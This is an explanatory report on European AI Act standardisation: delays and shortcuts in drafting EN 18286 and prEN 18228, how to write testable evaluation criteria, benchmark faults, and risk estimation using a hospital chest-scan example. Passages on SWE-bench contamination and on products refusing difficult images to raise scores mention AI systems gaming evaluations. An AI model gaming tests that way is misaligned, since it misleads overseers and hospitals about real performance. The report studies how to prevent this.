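Members had submitted 1,288 comments. JTC 21 set aside a five-day meeting in London in early March to deal with the requests for reconsideration. Going through every comment in five eight-hour days would have left less than two minutes for each, so the committee needed the editor's proposed answers first. After a further check against the request, the revised text went to a Formal Vote. The vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and this time the standard passed.

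Sources differ on when EN 18286 was approved. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) gives June, the month of the vote, while Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks regulation, gives 12 July. The later date probably marks a formal step after the vote. The standard gained its legal effect only on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's Implementing Decision 2026/2274, which cites it.

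The process took 37 months from request to final vote, and another four until citation. The failed enquiry added little to that, since the successful vote came less than five months after the enquiry ended, and the committee would have needed some of that time to edit the text anyway. Most of the delay came before the public saw a draft. The failure also gave the objectors some influence, because the committee had to win over enough of them to reverse the result. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the committee improved the text or only found wording that more countries could accept.

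### The drafts still to come

EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work. The AI Act also has requirements for the system itself, and the standards for those will come later. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European Standard.

| Draft | Subject | Last dated status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In public enquiry until the end of July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Under development in July 2026 |
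| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging, developed with SC 42 | Enquiry until 10 February 2026; under development in July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft circulated in March 2026; under development in July |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Under revision in February 2026; under development in July |

The risk management draft is the furthest along of those JTC 21 is writing itself. The committee finished a version in December 2025, but had to send it to the Commission and get a revised scope approved before the enquiry could begin. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* gives the end of July as the enquiry's closing date. If the enquiry lasts the usual three months, public comment began about four months after the draft was finished. If it draws as many comments as the quality management enquiry did, and the vote also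 fails, publication before early 2027 seems unlikely.

JTC 21 has also changed how it divides subjects among its drafts. In February 2026 one draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and another covered accuracy and robustness. By July, Portail Qualité listed separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight. Splitting a draft lets the committee finish an easy part without waiting for a hard one, but it requires more enquiries and votes.

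In September 2025, JTC 21's secretariat gave three reasons for the delays: the standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, agreement among so many interests takes time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard before. These reasons are plausible, though they come from the people responsible for the timetable. The Commission's timing must also have contributed, because it requested the standards while the law they were meant to support was still under negotiation, so the committee couldn't know exactly which requirements to cover. The drafts also depend on one another. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 referred readers to the risk management standard for more on fundamental rights while that standard was still a working draft.

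The delay has already changed the law. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lists the late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. This gives JTC 21 more time, but companies need much of that time too, because a company that first sees the final dataset standard in late 2027 can't go back and collect its training scans differently.

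### The shortcut of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met on 14–16 October 2025 and adopted a package of measures to speed up the development of standards. The package, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls exceptional, was meant to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them "for information and final comments" to the working groups, which ordinarily write the text themselves. The boards also allowed publication straight after a positive enquiry, without a Formal Vote. In that case the committee would address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

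Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). Critics argued that using fewer drafters and fewer steps weakened consensus, the principle on which the system's legitimacy rests. The drafts concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects on which members disagreed most.

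CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that they had consulted the European organisations that represent groups such as consumers, workers and small businesses. They stressed that the working groups would see each draft and that the enquiry would stay open to every national member and stakeholder.

The reply addresses access better than influence. Everyone can still comment, but after a positive vote the comments can't change the edition that companies will use. A draft can pass with 40 percent of the members against it if the countries in favour are populous enough. If a hospital association pointed out during the enquiry that the dataset standard lets companies label scans from a single radiologist's reading, the committee could normally fix that before the final vote. Under the shortcut, the clause could gain legal effect and stay in force until the next edition.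 CEN and CENELEC promised to start on that edition immediately, but companies will have built their products around the first one by the time it is published.

The objectors' position also has a drawback. While a committee looks for wider agreement, companies have no standard to follow, and the Commission becomes more likely to write the requirements itself or postpone the law. Forming the drafting group seems easier to defend than skipping the vote. Small groups often write clearer text than large ones, and the members can still reject it. Skipping the vote saves only a few months and removes the chance to correct known mistakes.

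The shortcut is available only after a positive enquiry, so it could not be used for EN 18286, which failed its enquiry. If a few more countries had voted yes and the boards had applied the shortcut, the committee could have left all 1,288 comments for the next edition.

ETUC reported in February 2026 that work had "accelerated significantly" since December, so the measures may have helped. But they probably haven't met their target for most of the drafts. A text still under development in July had to go through the Commission's review, three months of enquiry and final editing to be available by the end of December.

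### The proposal for a new Standardisation Regulation

On 7 October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the general rules for European standards in all fields, including AI. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the measures together would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

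The proposal would set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests. It would clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, technical requirements it adopts itself when suitable harmonised standards are missing. It would allow wider use of specifications from outside the European system under certain conditions, and let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. Companies could use interim documents to support conformity while the full standard was unfinished. Other provisions concern participation and free access to the standards.

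For the AI Act standards, clearer deadlines would probably have done little by themselves, since M/593 set a clear deadline and the committee missed it. We can also learn little about urgent subjects from the four-year estimate. EN 18286 took just over three years from request to final vote, which is faster than the proposed average, but it was still 14 months late because the original request had allowed only 23 months. For the estimate to help a law like the AI Act, the Commission would have to request standards earlier relative to the date the law applies, and only once the text is stable.

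A credible fallback might have more effect. If committee members know that the Commission will otherwise write the requirements, they have a reason to compromise. But a member who expects to prefer the Commission's version has a reason to hold out.

Interim documents would meet the most immediate need, because the chest-scan company could start collecting data under a provisional dataset standard instead of guessing what the final one will require. The company would bear the risk that the final text changes, so the rules would have to set how long evidence gathered under the interim version remains valid. The same question arises under the shortcut of October 2025, because the first edition is in effect provisional, even though it is not legally provisional.

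The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal and can change it. Even if they agree quickly, it will probably come too late to make much difference to the AI Act drafts already in progress.

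## Writing criteria that can be measured

Committees agree more easily on general wording than on numbers. Hospitals and companies can all accept "the system shall reliably flag urgent scans", because each can read it as a description of what they already do. If someone proposes that the system must flag 95 percent of urgent scans, a company whose product catches 93 percent has a reason to object, and other members may discover that they have been counting different things. The disagreement comes partly from commercial interest and partly from difficulties in measuring AI systems, most of which can be at least partly remedied.

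### Vague properties

"Reliably" might mean that the system catches most urgent scans, gives the same answer when it receives a scan twice, or doesn't crash at night. A committee can find out which meaning its members intend by asking each of them to describe an event that would count as a failure. If most of them describe an urgent scan left in the routine queue, the committee should measure the miss rate. The other two meanings need separate criteria.

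NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) sets out a draft method for customised assessments. An assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks", and each Block relates to a concept the organisation wants to measure. For the hospitals, an Event might be a week of ranking a live queue, a Tool might be a log of waiting times, and a Block might be the delay for urgent patients. A custom assessment suits a hospital deciding what to buy. A committee could use the same steps to clarify its objective, but it would then have to fix the Events so that every laboratory runs the same ones.

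NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a testing standard accepts that evaluators cannot turn every requirement into testable criteria. It suggests that they can sometimes assess an abstract concept, such as user satisfaction, without breaking it down completely. In such cases, a committee would do better to ask for a reasoned judgement than to assign a number to a property that cannot be counted.

### Tests that measure something else

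A well-documented example from software is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. An AI model receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after three software engineers reviewed each task.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because an OpenAI model had not solved them consistently. In 82 of them (59.4 percent), the tests or the description had serious faults. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for features that the description hadn't asked for. Faults are probably rarer in the rest of the benchmark, since OpenAI audited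 tasks that the model often failed, but these 82 tasks alone make up 16 percent of the total.

Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three of the projects review changes that the automated grader had scored as correct. The maintainers would not have accepted many of these changes into the software.

The hospitals could make both mistakes. If their test counts a scan as missed unless the system names the right condition, it would penalise a product that moves the scan to the top of the list for the wrong reason, even though the patient is seen just as quickly. If most of the patients in the test have drainage tubes, a product that only recognises the tubes could pass.

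The remedy is to have specialists examine a sample of passes and failures before anyone sets a pass mark, and to expect to discard many test items. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe a set of questions for AI models meant to be easy for people. They started with 315 families of closely related questions and removed 64 that too many people got wrong. They then removed 115 of the remaining 251 after a quality review found ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task.

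### Outputs that vary between runs

Many AI systems produce their outputs partly at random. If the next version of the chest-scan system used a language model, it might flag a scan on one run but not on another. Laboratories can often get identical outputs by fixing the hardware, the software versions and the random seed, which is the number the software uses to generate its random choices. But Bisconti and Galisai point out that these conditions often don't match real use, where the system runs on many machines under changing loads.

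One proposal is to define reproducibility as "stability of measured properties under controlled variation". A laboratory would first measure the miss rate with all conditions fixed, then vary them as they vary in production and report how much the miss rate changes. Providers could supply a packaged test environment so that a second laboratory can repeat the work. This is a better definition than identical outputs, because a hospital cares about the miss rate, not whether two runs match exactly. But the committee would also have to agree on how much change to accept.

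An average can also hide unreliable behaviour. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five runs out of six. Its average is 83 percent, but if we pick four of those six runs at random, the chance that all four are correct is only 33 percent:

C(5,4) / C(6,4) = 5/15 ≈ 0.33

Here C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. Kelly and colleagues extended this calculation to families of four related questions, with four runs of each, so that a model succeeds only if all 16 answers are right. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on single tries, but averaged 85.8 percent on the stricter measure. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

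These scores don't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The stricter measure also isn't necessary for every use. A hospital runs each scan through the model once, so the ordinary miss rate already includes misses that happen by chance. The stricter measure makes more sense for an agent that must repeat an operation all day without an error.

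### Results that depend on the test data

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the items in a fixed test, while generalised accuracy is performance on all items similar to them. The chest-scan company could know exactly how its product performs on 500 scans and still be unsure how it will perform on the next 500.

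Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy each need their own margin of error. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, explains that the usual formula gives margins that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalised accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions. A standard that uses a test to predict what will happen in hospitals needs generalised accuracy.

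The distinction also affects how a laboratory should spend its budget. If it runs n independent scans r times each, the variance of the average score is:

B/n + W/(n × r)

B is the variance between scans, because some are harder than others, and W is the variance between runs on the same scan. Repeating runs reduces only the error from W. Suppose the system catches 90 percent of urgent scans, with B at 0.06 and W at 0.03. With 500 scans and one run each, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. Running each scan ten times lowers it only to 1.1. Running 5,000 different scans once each takes the same number of runs and lowers it to 0.4. But each new scan needs a label, and labels cost far more than computer time, so companies will be tempted to repeat runs instead.

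Keller and colleagues also tested generalised linear mixed models, a more complex method, on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's capability, and can give narrower margins of error from the same data. It needs more assumptions but provides ways to check some of them. A standard could reasonably permit the method if the laboratory reports those assumptions, but requiring it would exclude small laboratories without a statistician.

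Committees can't safely rely on human judgement to decide which test items are hard for AI. On one benchmark, NIST found that the difficulty question writers assigned was only weakly related to the difficulty for AI models. In Humanity's First Exam, questions that all four human testers solved were no easier for the models than questions that three of them solved. If radiologists pick 500 scans that seem suitably difficult, they may leave out scans that are hard for the system.

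A random sample from the intended patients avoids this, provided the committee specifies which patients, hospitals, scanners and period that population covers. Searching old radiology reports for urgent scans would be cheaper than labelling a random sample, but it would leave out every urgent scan that the hospital's own radiologists missed, and these are probably among the hardest.

### How many scans a number needs

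Suppose the hospitals want to show that the system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent scans. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of testing n independent scans without a miss would be 0.999 to the power n. For 95 percent confidence, the laboratory needs enough scans to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 urgent scans without a single miss. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. If 5 percent of all scans are urgent, the laboratory would have to collect about 60,000 scans to find that many. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million urgent scans, or 60 million scans in total, so claims of that kind need evidence besides testing.

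The shortcut is also useful for small groups. If 50 of the urgent scans come from an old type of scanner and the system catches them all, the laboratory can conclude only that the miss rate on that scanner is below about 6 percent.

A rule that permits one miss needs about 4,740 scans. The laboratory has to choose between the two rules before it starts. If it plans for 3,000 scans but extends the test to 4,740 after one miss, a system that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 gets a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5 percent to nearly 8 percent.

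The trials also have to be independent, so running 500 scans six times does not amount to 3,000 trials. In Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time on single tries and answered all 16 parts of a family correctly 92.4 percent of the time. The second figure would have been about 70 percent if all its errors had been independent, but they were concentrated on a few questions. Several scans of the same patient are not independent either, because a system that misses the first is more likely to miss the others.

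Less demanding thresholds need fewer scans, but the decision is not much simpler. If the system catches 450 of 500 urgent scans, its score is 90 percent, with a 95 percent margin of about 2.6 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 0.026

Suppose the standard requires a score of at least 90 percent on 500 scans. A system whose true rate is exactly 90 percent will pass about half the time, depending on which scans are in the sample. If the company is allowed three attempts, each with new scans, it has about a seven in eight chance of passing at least once.

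The committee could instead require the result to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is above 90 percent. To pass, the system could then miss no more than 38 of the 500, a score of 92.4 percent. A system with a true rate of exactly 90 percent would pass less than one time in 20, but one with a true rate of 92.4 percent would fail nearly half the time. The first rule gives the benefit of the doubt to the seller and the second gives it to the buyer, so some arguments that appear to be about statistics may be about who should get it. A larger sample reduces both kinds of mistake but costs more to test.

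To be testable, a clause such as "The system shall have 90 percent sensitivity" also has to state the population, the sample size, the confidence level and the decision rule, including what happens after a failed attempt.

### Models that change after the test

NIST's testing outline treats evaluation results as valid only for a limited time, because both the system and its surroundings can change. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but by the final evaluation Google had retired it and was routing requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that had built its product on that service would have been selling something different from what it had tested, and might not have noticed.

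A model's score depends on its settings as well as its version. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 44.7 percent on the strict measure when it was set to reason at length, and 8.0 percent with minimal reasoning. The software around a model can also have a large effect. The research organisation Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which documents its own use of the benchmark, that scores improved significantly after it upgraded its test software and raised its token limits in February 2026. A certificate should therefore identify the model version, the settings and the surrounding software.

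Repeating the full test after every update would cost too much. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards distinguish what a provider can monitor continuously, what needs periodic testing and which changes require a formal reassessment. The provider would write down the rule for reassessment in advance. For the chest-scan system, changing the score above which it flags a scan would trigger a new test, but changing the colour scheme would not.

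Monitoring can take months to detect a problem. Suppose a hospital has 100 urgent scans a month and the system normally misses 3 of them. If the hospital investigates whenever it sees 7 or more misses in a month, it will have a false alarm in about 3 percent of months. If the miss rate doubles to 6 percent, the count will reach 7 in only about 40 percent of months, so the hospital may take two or three months to notice. A lower alarm level would find the problem sooner but cause more false alarms. Hospitals could also pool their results to have more scans to assess each month. NIST AI 800-4 draws on workshops and a literature review to identify current practices and difficulties in this kind of monitoring, and a standards committee could build on it.

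### Developers who train towards the test

When a product's sales depend on a test, developers have a reason to prepare for it. They can also train models on the test questions by accident, because public questions end up in the text they collect. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the original solutions or exact details of the task descriptions for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

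Scores kept rising. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the model-ranking company Vals AI, gives a top score of 97 percent on 1 September 2026, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark. A model with that score fails only 15 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI had judged 82 of the tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written, so the model must have passed at least 67 of these unless someone had since repaired them. A near-perfect score on a test with that many faults is a reason to suspect that the model had seen the answers, although some models may guess the missing details from the rest of the code.

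Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", having previously estimated that 5 to 10 percent of its tasks contained errors, well below what OpenAI's audit implies. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best models' scores on it rose from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

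The test set SWE-bench Verified lasted about 18 months before OpenAI stopped using it. A standard often takes two or three years to write, so one that names a particular test set could be out of date by the time it appears. A safer standard would specify how to build, check and retire test sets, and would let laboratories replace them without a new vote.

Keeping the questions secret helps. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faults like those OpenAI found in the public tasks. Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. Epoch AI has begun to audit other people's benchmarks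 (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For the chest-scan test, an independent laboratory could hold the scans, publish a small sample and let outside radiologists inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement. It should also limit how often a company can submit, because repeated scores reveal information about even the hidden scans.

### Different uses, different thresholds

Even with a perfect test, hospitals could reasonably disagree about the pass mark. A missed flag delays the reading of a patient's scan by less than an hour in an emergency department where radiologists read every scan within an hour, but it can cause a three-day delay in a clinic that leaves unflagged scans over the weekend. The same miss rate could be acceptable in one and dangerous in the other, depending on who decides how much risk is acceptable.

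This is why Bisconti and Galisai leave thresholds to sectoral standards. The horizontal standard would contain what they call hooks, places where a sectoral standard can insert its own targets. A clinical standard and a rail standard could then refer to the same tests for accurate confidence estimates or unfamiliar inputs, but set different limits and operating conditions. Laboratories could use the same tools and skills for both.

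The division saves work, but how demanding a threshold is depends on the test set. Catching 95 percent of obvious cases may be easier than catching 85 percent of a realistic mixture. If the clinical committee picks 95 percent before anybody has assembled the scans, it doesn't know how hard that threshold will be to meet. It would do better to test several existing products and some radiologists on the scans first, then set the threshold using those results.

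Splitting the work can also leave some requirements unchecked. Bisconti and Galisai warn that the authorities responsible for the sector and those responsible for digital technology may each assume that the other is checking a particular control. They recommend cross-training and cooperation. A list showing which document covers each requirement would also help, because an empty row would show the gap before the product reached a hospital.

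### Rewriting a weak clause

The hospitals' first draft might contain this sentence:

> The system shall reliably flag urgent scans.

A testable version is much longer. The numbers are illustrative:

> The laboratory shall randomly select scans of adults taken in the past 12 months at five hospitals that supplied no training data, using one scan per patient, until it has 500 urgent and 1,000 non-urgent scans. Two radiologists who cannot see the system's output shall label each scan, and a third shall settle disagreements. The laboratory shall run the system once on each scan, using the version and settings on sale, and shall count any scan the system rejects as an error. The system passes if it makes no more than 16 errors on urgent scans and no more than 84 on non-urgent scans. The first limit gives 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent, and the second gives the same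 confidence that the false-flag rate is below 10 percent. The provider shall not resubmit a version that has failed. Before releasing any change to the model, its settings or its image processing, the provider shall have the laboratory repeat the test with new scans.

The limit on false flags is necessary because a system that marks every scan as urgent never misses an urgent one. The rule on rejected scans prevents a product from improving its score by refusing difficult images. Humanity's First Exam counted refusals as failures, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0 percent on the strict measure. It would have scored 67.4 percent if refusals had counted as correct.

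The third radiologist costs money, but label errors would quickly use up the allowance. If 3 percent of the 500 scans labelled "urgent" were not really urgent, a system that judged every scan correctly would appear to miss 15, one short of the limit.

Companies would probably object to the sample size first. A product that really misses 3 percent of urgent scans is well within the 5 percent target, but it would meet the limit of 16 misses only about two times in three. With 2,000 urgent scans and a limit of 83 misses, it would pass more than 99 times in 100. If 5 percent of scans are urgent, the laboratory would then need about 40,000 scans instead of 10,000, and the companies would have to decide whether reducing the risk of an undeserved failure justifies the extra labelling.

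## Safety: setting and meeting a limit on risk

A laboratory can show that the chest-scan system misses fewer than 5 percent of urgent scans even if nobody has decided whether 5 percent is safe. To decide that, somebody has to work out what happens to the patients whose scans the system misses, set a limit on the harm and show that the product stays within it. Risk management standards describe how to do this, but the provider chooses the limit. Functional safety standards, which cover equipment that people rely on to prevent accidents, give numerical limits, but these suit machinery better than trained models. No formal safety standard covers the most capable general-purpose models, and their developers work from an EU code of practice and their own policies.

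### The draft standard on risk management

JTC 21 is writing prEN 18228 to support Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), takes its approach from product safety. To conform, a provider would have to repeat a set process throughout the product's life and keep the records in a risk management file. An assessor would check the file for a plan, the provider's limits on risk, test results and evidence that the provider acted on them.

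No company can yet be sure of conforming, because the draft has a normative reference to another unfinished draft, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The text can also change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that in April the committee was reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the draft. iTeh Standards' catalogue page, *AI Risk Management*, dates the start of the enquiry to 7 May 2026 and the planned publication to 30 March 2027. CEN-CENELEC had given the end of July as the closing date, but *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN, invited comments until 11 November. If the committee had to wait for the German comments, it has about as long to finish and publish the standard as EN 18286 took to get from the end of its enquiry to its final vote.

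### One hazard, step by step

Suppose a hospital takes 24,000 chest scans a year, of which 1,200 are urgent. All figures in this example are invented, and the example treats all urgent conditions alike to keep the arithmetic simple.

The provider first writes down the intended purpose, which here is to flag urgent scans of adults so that radiologists read them sooner. The draft's definition of intended purpose also covers claims in sales material. If the provider advertises in a brochure that hospitals can manage with fewer radiologists at night, it has to assess the product for hospitals that reduce their night staff. It must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, whether deliberate or accidental, such as a short-staffed hospital leaving all unflagged scans until Monday. The provider must include such misuse in the analysis even if the instructions forbid it, because it is still foreseeable.

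The next step is to identify hazards, and an annex gives examples. The draft distinguishes a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from a hazardous situation, in which people are exposed to it. Here the hazard is a wrong "not urgent" mark. The hazardous situation is a patient with a collapsed lung waiting in the routine queue, and harm occurs if the patient gets worse before anyone reads the scan. Separating the two shows the provider that it can intervene either by making wrong marks rarer or by shortening the wait.

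The provider then estimates the risk. Suppose the system misses 3 percent of urgent scans, a quarter of the patients it misses wait dangerously long, and one in ten of those suffers serious harm:

1,200 × 0.03 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.9 serious harms per hospital per year

The same risk can sound trivial or alarming depending on how it is expressed. Here, it is one serious harm in about 27,000 scans, a 59 percent chance of at least one in a given hospital each year, or 180 a year across 200 hospitals. The draft, like the AI Act, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but this definition doesn't specify which event the probability refers to. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) recommends requiring estimates under several interpretations. That would take the provider almost no extra work here and would prevent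 it from reporting only the figure per scan.

The provider needs acceptability criteria to judge the estimate. The draft deals with these in an early clause, before the analysis, which is sensible because a provider that has already calculated 0.9 will be tempted to set the limit at 1. If the provider has set a limit of 0.3 serious harms per hospital per year for any single hazard, an estimate of 0.9 exceeds the limit and the provider has to reduce the risk.

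Suppose that before the hospital bought the system, radiologists read scans in order of arrival and 8 percent of urgent patients waited dangerously long. That was 96 patients a year and, at one in ten, 9.6 serious harms. Under a different criterion, "no more harm than before", the system would pass easily without further work. But the patients it misses are worse off than before. Because flagged scans keep moving ahead of theirs, 25 percent of them wait too long instead of 8 percent. When the provider picks the criterion, it makes a moral decision about whether a large overall benefit justifies this.

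The numbers have to come from testing, and the AI Act requires tests against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. Testers can measure the miss rate in a laboratory, but they can measure how long patients wait only in a hospital. The draft therefore has a clause on testing in real-world conditions, meaning a temporary trial in the setting where people will use the system. The last figure, the share of delayed patients who suffer harm, would probably have to come from medical research, because delaying patients to measure it would be unethical.

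The provider then chooses risk controls in a fixed order of preference, called the hierarchy of risk control. Under Article 9, it must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add protective measures for the remaining risks, and also give users information and, where appropriate, training. Suppose the provider lowers the score at which the system flags a scan, which reduces misses to 2 percent but adds about 900 false flags a year. It also adds a rule to the queue software that moves any scan unread after two hours to the top.

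| Stage | Missed urgent scans a year | Share of those patients who wait dangerously long | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls | 36 | 25% | 0.9 |
| After lowering the flagging score | 24 | 25% | 0.6 |
| After adding the two-hour rule | 24 | 10% | 0.24 |

The provider also warns hospitals not to leave unflagged scans overnight, but it claims no reduction in risk from the warning. Information comes last in the hierarchy because it works only if busy people read it, remember it and have the staff to act on it.

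The residual risk of 0.24 is below the limit of 0.3, but the provider still has to verify that the controls work. Suppose a new test finds 10 misses in 500 urgent scans, or 2 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 3.4 percent, which would raise the risk to 0.4. The product therefore meets the limit only if the provider uses the best estimate rather than the cautious one. Gasiola and colleagues describe both as possible readings of "probability", and warn of a worse one, under which a harm that nobody has observed has a probability of zero. That reading would give a provider a reason to collect as little data as possible. A standard should state which estimate to use so that results are comparable.

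A product can also meet the limit for each hazard and still be too dangerous overall. If false flags that delay other patients add 0.15 serious harms a year and breakdowns add 0.10, each is within the limit for a single hazard, but the total is 0.49. The draft therefore has providers set separate criteria for the overall residual risk. Assessing the total also reveals controls that shift risk from one hazard to another, as the lower flagging score does by adding false flags.

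After sale, the provider collects and reviews information and acts on it. At 0.24 harms a year, a single hospital would see about one every four years, too few to notice a change. Pooled reports from 200 hospitals would contain about 48 a year. Waiting times would show a problem sooner. If radiologists came to trust the system and ignored the two-hour rule, the share of missed patients who wait too long could rise from 10 to 40 percent, and the harm would quadruple without any change in the model.

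### Who decides what is acceptable

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". "Objective" doesn't narrow the choice much, since a limit of 3 serious harms a year is as easy to check as one of 0.3. Two companies could sell the same chest-scan system, one with a limit ten times the other's, and both could conform if each justified its limit as the draft requires.

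Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for the danger that providers who choose how to calculate risk will choose a method that makes their product look safe. According to the draft's definitions, as reproduced by iTeh Standards, an acceptable risk is one accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", but a company's risk manager has no special knowledge of those values and has a product to sell. The draft includes a note that consultation helps to bring in different views, and an annex on objective evidence for the criteria, but neither is binding.

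The reply to this criticism is that medical devices have worked this way for years. The scope of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for devices, contains almost the same sentence about risk levels. The European amendment to this standard, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), limits the manufacturer's freedom, because its risk criteria must comply with EU device law, which in many places requires risks to be "reduced as far as possible". For most devices above low risk, a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated, also reviews the manufacturer's evidence before sale. Some product standards also set numerical limits, for example on the electric current that may leak from a device into a patient.

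This reply works well for the chest-scan system, which is itself a medical device, but less well for most other high-risk AI. The AI Act lets most providers of hiring or credit-scoring software assess their own conformity, so no outsider has to review the criteria before sale. Those fields also have few product standards with numbers that providers could use. Authorities can still investigate later, but by then the software may have rejected thousands of applicants.

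Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called the phrase "as far as possible" unworkable, especially on a narrow reading. A hospital, for example, could always reduce the risk further by having a second radiologist read every scan immediately, but then it would have no use for the AI system. They preferred a test of reasonableness that takes costs and benefits into account, with guidance from regulators and input from the people affected. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* draws on a similar idea from safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is out of proportion to the benefit. The final Act's wording, "as far as technically feasible", still doesn't mention cost.

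A committee covering every kind of AI couldn't sensibly have set one numerical limit in prEN 18228, but it could ask providers to publish their criteria for acceptable risk. A hospital could then see if one company tolerated ten times as much harm as another, and a sectoral committee could compare providers' limits when writing its own. Outsiders could also judge the draft more easily if they knew who had argued for what. A complainant in a European Ombudsman case had asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of its Working Group 2, which is responsible for the draft. In August 2025 the Commission replied that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly.

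### Fundamental rights

Product safety has traditionally dealt with injuries. The AI Act also covers interference with fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that the EU had never before used harmonised standards and the CE mark, the label that declares a product's conformity with EU law, to show compliance with these rights.

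prEN 18228 brings rights into the usual formula by counting any interference with them as harm. An interference needs no further damage. If a hospital employee opens a patient's scan without permission, that is an interference with the patient's privacy, even if the patient never finds out and nothing else happens. The definition follows the law, but it makes severity hard to estimate, because there may be no injury or loss to measure.

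Money is an obvious but poor unit for a limit on risk. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay one person €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data. That payment compensates for a past wrong and doesn't entitle a company to plan for a thousand such transfers as long as its product earns more than €400,000.

For some rights, the size of the risk isn't the main consideration. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which people may lawfully interfere with under certain conditions. A benefit elsewhere can't make up for violating an absolute right. With a qualified right, much depends on the purpose. The law may allow a hospital to store chest scans for treatment but forbid a company to store the same scans for advertising, even if the scans are equally likely to be exposed, and to the same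 extent.

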